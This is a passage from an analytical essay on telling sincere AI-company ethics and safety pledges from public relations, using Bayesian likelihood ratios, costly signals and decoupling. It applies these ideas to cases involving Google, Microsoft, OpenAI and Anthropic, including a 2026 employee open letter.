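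The experience with certification applies to the evaluators now working inside AI companies. If they only confirm that a company follows its own safety framework, they may approve a company whose framework requires little. METR's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is closer to measuring emissions than to inspecting a management system.

Other findings transfer less well to AI. King and Lenox could study thousands of plants using a public record of what each released, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has a handful of leading companies and no comparable public record of harm. Most of these companies have signed similar pledges, which leaves few non-signatories to compare them with. The worst outcomes people fear from AI might happen once or never, so a good record over several years would be weak evidence that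 the danger is low. AI companies also lack the nuclear industry's protection from competition, and no American regulator routinely inspects their laboratories.

Some AI pledges also get more public attention than climate targets did. Journalists noticed within a day when Google deleted its list of prohibited uses, and customers punished OpenAI over a weekend for its Pentagon contract. Missed climate targets passed without comment, which is less likely to happen when the best-known AI companies break their best-known promises. Other broken promises are still quite likely to pass that way. Google, for example, set no deadline for replacing the outside council it closed in 2019, so reporters have never had a missed deadline to write about.

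## How to tell a working commitment from public relations

Google published AI principles in 2018, left a military drone contest in February 2026 and signed a Pentagon agreement without binding limits two months later. A defender of the company would mention that it left the contest, while a critic would mention the agreement. Both facts are relevant, but it is hard to decide how much each should count.

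Evidence helps only if it is more likely to come from a company that means its promise than from one that doesn't. Here, a company means its promise if it would accept a real loss to keep that promise even when its managers expected nobody to notice.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule for weighing evidence is a form of Bayes' theorem. The new odds that a company means its promise equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the company means its promise, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company does not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%.

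Here is an example with invented numbers, for a company with a record like Google's. The reader starts undecided, at even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if the company means it | Probability if it does not | Ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes AI principles | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| It leaves a lucrative contest after an ethics review | 30% | 5% | 6 | 87% |
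| It signs a contract without binding limits over staff objections | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 66% |

Publishing principles is weak evidence of sincerity, because almost any company would do it. Leaving the contest is much stronger evidence, because an insincere company would do it very rarely, even though a sincere one would do it only 30% of the time.

Google's official reason for leaving the contest was a lack of "resourcing". If the ethics review may not have been the real reason, leaving is weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company can also run short of engineers. The ratio for leaving then falls from 6 to 2, and the probability that the company means its promise falls from 66% to 39%. Changing the figures for publishing principles to 95% and 70% would only raise that probability from 66% to 70%.

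The exercise helps identify which disagreements are worth pursuing, but the 66% figure is not a measurement of Google's sincerity. Two people arguing about Google's principles are probably wasting their time, whereas a document showing why Google left the contest could change either person's mind.

### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the company is sincere and when it is not. Suppose a second newspaper reports on the ethics review from the same leaked records as the first. Because it has those records, it would probably print the story whether or not the company was sincere, so its report should add almost nothing. Multiplying by 6 again would wrongly raise the reader's estimate from 87% to 98%. The ratio for each new item should take into account what the reader already knows.

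In corporate ethics, several pieces of evidence often share one cause, and counting each separately overstates the evidence. One decision to improve a company's reputation can produce a set of principles, a training course, a review board and an annual report. Critics make the same mistake if they count a contract, the petition against it and the resignations that followed as three separate failures. A rough remedy is to group the items that share a cause and count each group once.

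Google's withdrawal from the contest may have influenced its decision to sign the Pentagon agreement. A manager who worried in April that the withdrawal had annoyed the Pentagon would have had an extra reason to sign. If so, the signature is slightly weaker evidence about Google's sincerity than it would be on its own.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal has a high likelihood ratio if the price would put off an insincere company more than a sincere one. Anthropic's promise to pause was a case of tied hands, a commitment that is costly to break, though the company apparently paid for dropping it more in criticism than in money. Google's ethics courses were a small sunk cost, paid at the start. The brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, called *Decoding Intentions*, adds two more kinds:

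- **Installment costs.** The sender keeps paying in the future, as with continuing verification. Anthropic has to go on giving METR access and putting up with what it publishes.
- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays at the start but can recover the expense later, depending on what it does. Research to make AI models easier to interpret is an example, because it may also produce better models.

Installment costs seem the most useful for judging a promise to listen, because they fall due every month and outsiders can often tell when a company stops paying. Reducible costs are weaker evidence, since a company that expected to recover the money might spend it for purely commercial reasons.

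The same act can also become more or less risky for a company. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive of 5 June ordered US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A supplier that insists on limits now risks losing business across the government, which makes holding out better evidence of sincerity and giving in weaker evidence against it. If the directive raised the chances of signing in the example to 50% for a sincere company and 90% for an insincere one, signing would lower the reader's belief in the company's sincerity from 87% to only 79%.

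### Decoupling

A company can also break a promise that its leaders meant. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal policies to satisfy outsiders while their daily work goes on much as before, a pattern known as decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but seldom visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

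Decoupling takes two forms. In the first, practice departs from policy, as when Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. In the second, people follow the policy but it does not achieve its purpose, as with the certified procedures of Responsible Care. Ali and colleagues expected the second form in AI ethics, because outsiders now punish companies that openly ignore their policies and the results of ethics work are hard to measure.

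Reading a policy carefully will not reveal either problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria to establish what the companies had committed to do. This work is necessary because nobody can check a promise without knowing what it requires, but finding out whether staff follow the frameworks takes other evidence.

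Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Coworkers were generally friendly to the ethics workers and said they wanted to help, but managers had not given the ethics workers authority to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and the budget, and often consulted the ethics team after training the model. Interviewees reported better experiences when a team came to them while it was still deciding what to build.

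Some of the obstacles were ordinary. An intern at a company that made its money from keeping people engaged had to show that the company would lose more by leaving harmful content alone than by slowing its spread. He never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. One ethics worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. A director at a company that academics had criticised for racially biased algorithms said he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

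The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample probably lacks the people under the tightest restrictions. Still, Ali and colleagues did not conclude that the whole activity was ethics washing. Ethics workers sometimes did change products, depending on whom they knew and how persuasive they were. A company can therefore have true stories of staff improving a product, as Google had with Gmail's suggested replies, without having a process for repeating that. Whether the ethics team can delay a launch, and at what stage it first sees a product, is more informative than such stories.

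### Whether talk can change conduct

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a company's talk about corporate social responsibility (CSR) ideals it has not reached can help it improve. They consider speaking a kind of action, so they find the contrast between words and deeds too simple. Their view challenges the discussion so far, which has treated a gap between words and conduct as a bad sign.

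The researcher Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive told her that public statements act as a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies*. People who help produce such statements have an interest in thinking the statements matter. Still, public statements could plausibly work this way in AI. DeepMind's staff could ask Google in 2026 to restore a particular commitment because the company had once published it, and Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance gave it a rule to apply once journalists had shown what its customer was storing.

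*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual paper, argues that managers' talk first attracts scrutiny from their own staff. It argues that if managers simply keep repeating the talk, the tension with what staff see every day leads staff to disengage.

The two views imply different outcomes when a pledge conflicts with a business plan. If pledges influence conduct, companies would usually keep the pledge and bring their conduct closer to it, whereas if pledges are public relations, companies would weaken or drop them. Google deleted its list of prohibited uses and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Anthropic kept its two limits on military use and Microsoft cut off an intelligence unit. Because these are only the cases that made the news, they give little evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

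A good test would follow one pledge through a company's internal papers over several years and look for managers citing it before they made a decision. Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, a case study of how a company's aspirations entered its strategy documents over time, offers a model. The test would also need a comparison with decisions the pledge did not cover. If Google's cloud business turned away more surveillance customers after 2018 than before, the principles might be responsible, or the company might just have become choosier. If it turned away no more customers than before in fields the principles did not cover, the principles would be the more plausible explanation.

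Christensen and his co-authors also expose a weakness in the likelihood method, which treats sincerity as fixed. A promise that managers made cynically in 2018 may constrain their successors in 2026, and a sincere promise may lapse. It is safer to ask whether a company will keep a particular promise over the next year than whether the company is sincere.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories by the next day.

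On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on 30 November. These events alone don't show that the employees had persuaded their bosses.

The order of events doesn't establish that. Amodei had signed the letter himself. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter. By one estimate in Mowshowitz's post, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. The share was highest where the chief executive had signed,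 which could equally mean that he influenced the staff or that they influenced him.

The letter and the executives' later statements could also have had a common cause. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, a week before the letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attack seemed to have alarmed people inside and outside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed his change of mind to the attack and to the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI since roughly the summer, and did not list the letter as a reason.

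Other events happened closer to the time of his essay. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace". *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry a few days before the essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon's resignation, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

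Commercial interest is another explanation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. This explains Amodei's position better than it explains why Altman agreed, since Altman's company was behind, though he had to answer for the Hugging Face attack.

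The executives' calls for a slowdown have so many possible explanations that they are weak evidence that the letter worked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such calls had a 60% chance of following if the letter influenced executives and a 50% chance if it did not. A reader who began at even odds would end at about 55%. The letter may have had smaller effects. It probably gave Amodei some of his vocabulary, since he linked to it when he used the phrase "pacing the frontier", and it may have made agreement easier for Altman. A draft of Amodei's plan from before 28 July would be better evidence, because readers could compare it with the published plan.

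An assessment of open letters should also count the ones that failed, because anyone who studied only the letters that preceded a welcome decision would greatly overestimate what letters achieve. When Google and OpenAI staff signed their joint letter on military AI in February, both companies were reportedly already negotiating with the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies later reached agreements with the Pentagon.

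Anonymous signatures on the letter "Pacing the Frontier" offer a little evidence about internal engagement. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by the evening it appeared, 267 did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may simply value their privacy, but nearly a quarter of the signatories preferred not to give their names even though both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

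### Quiet refusals

When a company turns down a customer, it usually has no reason to announce the decision. The customer may have asked for confidentiality, and the company may hope to sell it something else later. Other companies may have made decisions similar to Google's withdrawal from the drone contest without the news leaking.

How much the absence of a known refusal should count against a company depends on how often refusals become public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a given year a sincere company has an 80% chance of refusing a project on ethical grounds and an insincere one has a 20% chance, but only one refusal in ten becomes public. Outsiders will then see no refusal from 92% of sincere companies and 98% of insincere ones. A reader who initially thought a company 50% likely to be sincere, and then heard of no refusal, should lower that estimate only to 48%.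 If every refusal were public, the reader should lower it to 20%.

Critics therefore cannot infer much from a company's failure to name a project it stopped. But the company also cannot expect credit for refusals it keeps secret, because an insincere competitor could just as easily hint at secret refusals of its own.

### The five questions applied to the cases

The table leaves out the White House commitments and the pledges in other industries, which cover too many companies for a single answer.

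| Case | Can outsiders check? | Did it hear people first? | Did a decision change? | What did it give up? | How did it handle revisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Project Maven, 2018 | Mainly through leaks | No, it had already signed | Yes, it did not renew | About $10 million a year and hopes of much more | It wrote principles after the protest |
| Google: outside council, 2019 | Partly; it named the members and planned a report | Not its own staff | Yes, it closed the council | Little; the council had no powers | It admitted poor preparation but named no successor |
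| Google: new principles, 2025 | The text, yes; compliance, hardly | No sign of it | None known | Nothing | It did not mention deleting the list |
| Google: drone contest, 2026 | Only through leaked records | Yes, an internal review | Apparently | A chance at $100 million | It gave a different official reason |
| Google: Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Hardly; the work is classified | Staff objected, but leaders gave no substantive reply | None known | Nothing known | None known |
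| Microsoft: Israeli military, 2025–26 | Partly; the full report is secret | Staff objected, but its first review found no violation | Yes, after a leak | Some revenue, perhaps already leaving | It announced new checks under its own control |
| OpenAI: Model Spec survey, 2025 | Yes, to a large extent | Yes | Slightly | Staff time | It explained which proposals it rejected |
| OpenAI: well-being council, 2025–26 | Only through leaks | After the announcement, before the launch | It shelved the product; the cause is unclear | Possible sales | It published neither the advice nor a reply |
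| OpenAI: Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Partly; it released extracts | No | Yes, within three days | Little; it kept the contract | Altman admitted haste |
| Anthropic: promise to pause, 2023–26 | Yes at first, less so later | It named no outsiders | No known case | Nothing known while the promise stood | Openly, with board approval, citing competition |
| Anthropic: limits on military use, 2026 | Yes, through court records | Little evidence | No, it kept the limits | Up to $200 million, plus the effects of the designation | It made none |
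| Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators, 2026 | Partly; both can redact | Yes, before some releases | Some changes to monitoring and reports | Staff time and some secrecy | Either company can end the access |

Adding up the favourable answers in each row would be a mistake, because they differ in strength and are evidence for different things. The row for OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec has more favourable answers than the row for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI risked far less by running the survey than Anthropic did by refusing. OpenAI changed its Pentagon terms quickly, but a company that cared only about sales might have done the same.

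### Records that would make listening checkable

Many of the uncertain entries in the table are uncertain because only the company has the relevant papers. It could publish them, or a summary, without giving anyone else power over its decisions:

1. What managers planned to do before they consulted anybody, with a date.
2. Whom they asked, when, and who chose those people.
3. The main objections and the company's answers, including its reasons for rejecting some.
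4. How many projects its reviewers approved, altered, delayed and stopped each year.
5. How often management overruled the reviewers, as Alex Turner proposed to Google.
6. The revenue or time the company expected to lose by keeping a promise, estimated when it made the decision. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead, and figures would let readers judge how much.
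7. Every version of the pledge, with the name of whoever approved it and the new evidence behind the change. Anthropic's changelog already covers part of this.
8. What outside evaluators asked to see and did not get, and what the company forbids former employees to say.

Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that each promise to a government specify in advance what evidence would show that the company had kept it. They also suggest that companies report on their actions six months after signing. They accept that some secrecy is legitimate, for instance about the security of model weights, and that a company may not be free to publish what it has shared with a government. Companies could deal with many such cases by delaying publication or by publishing only yearly totals, such as a count of refused military projects that doesn't identify the customers.

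Companies could game these records. A manager who knew the original plan would become public might write an extreme one, then present the intended plan as a concession to critics. One safeguard would be to give an outside evaluator the original plan before the consultation, along with the budget and staffing papers that a genuine plan would have produced. The evaluator could then report whether the company had been preparing to carry out that plan.
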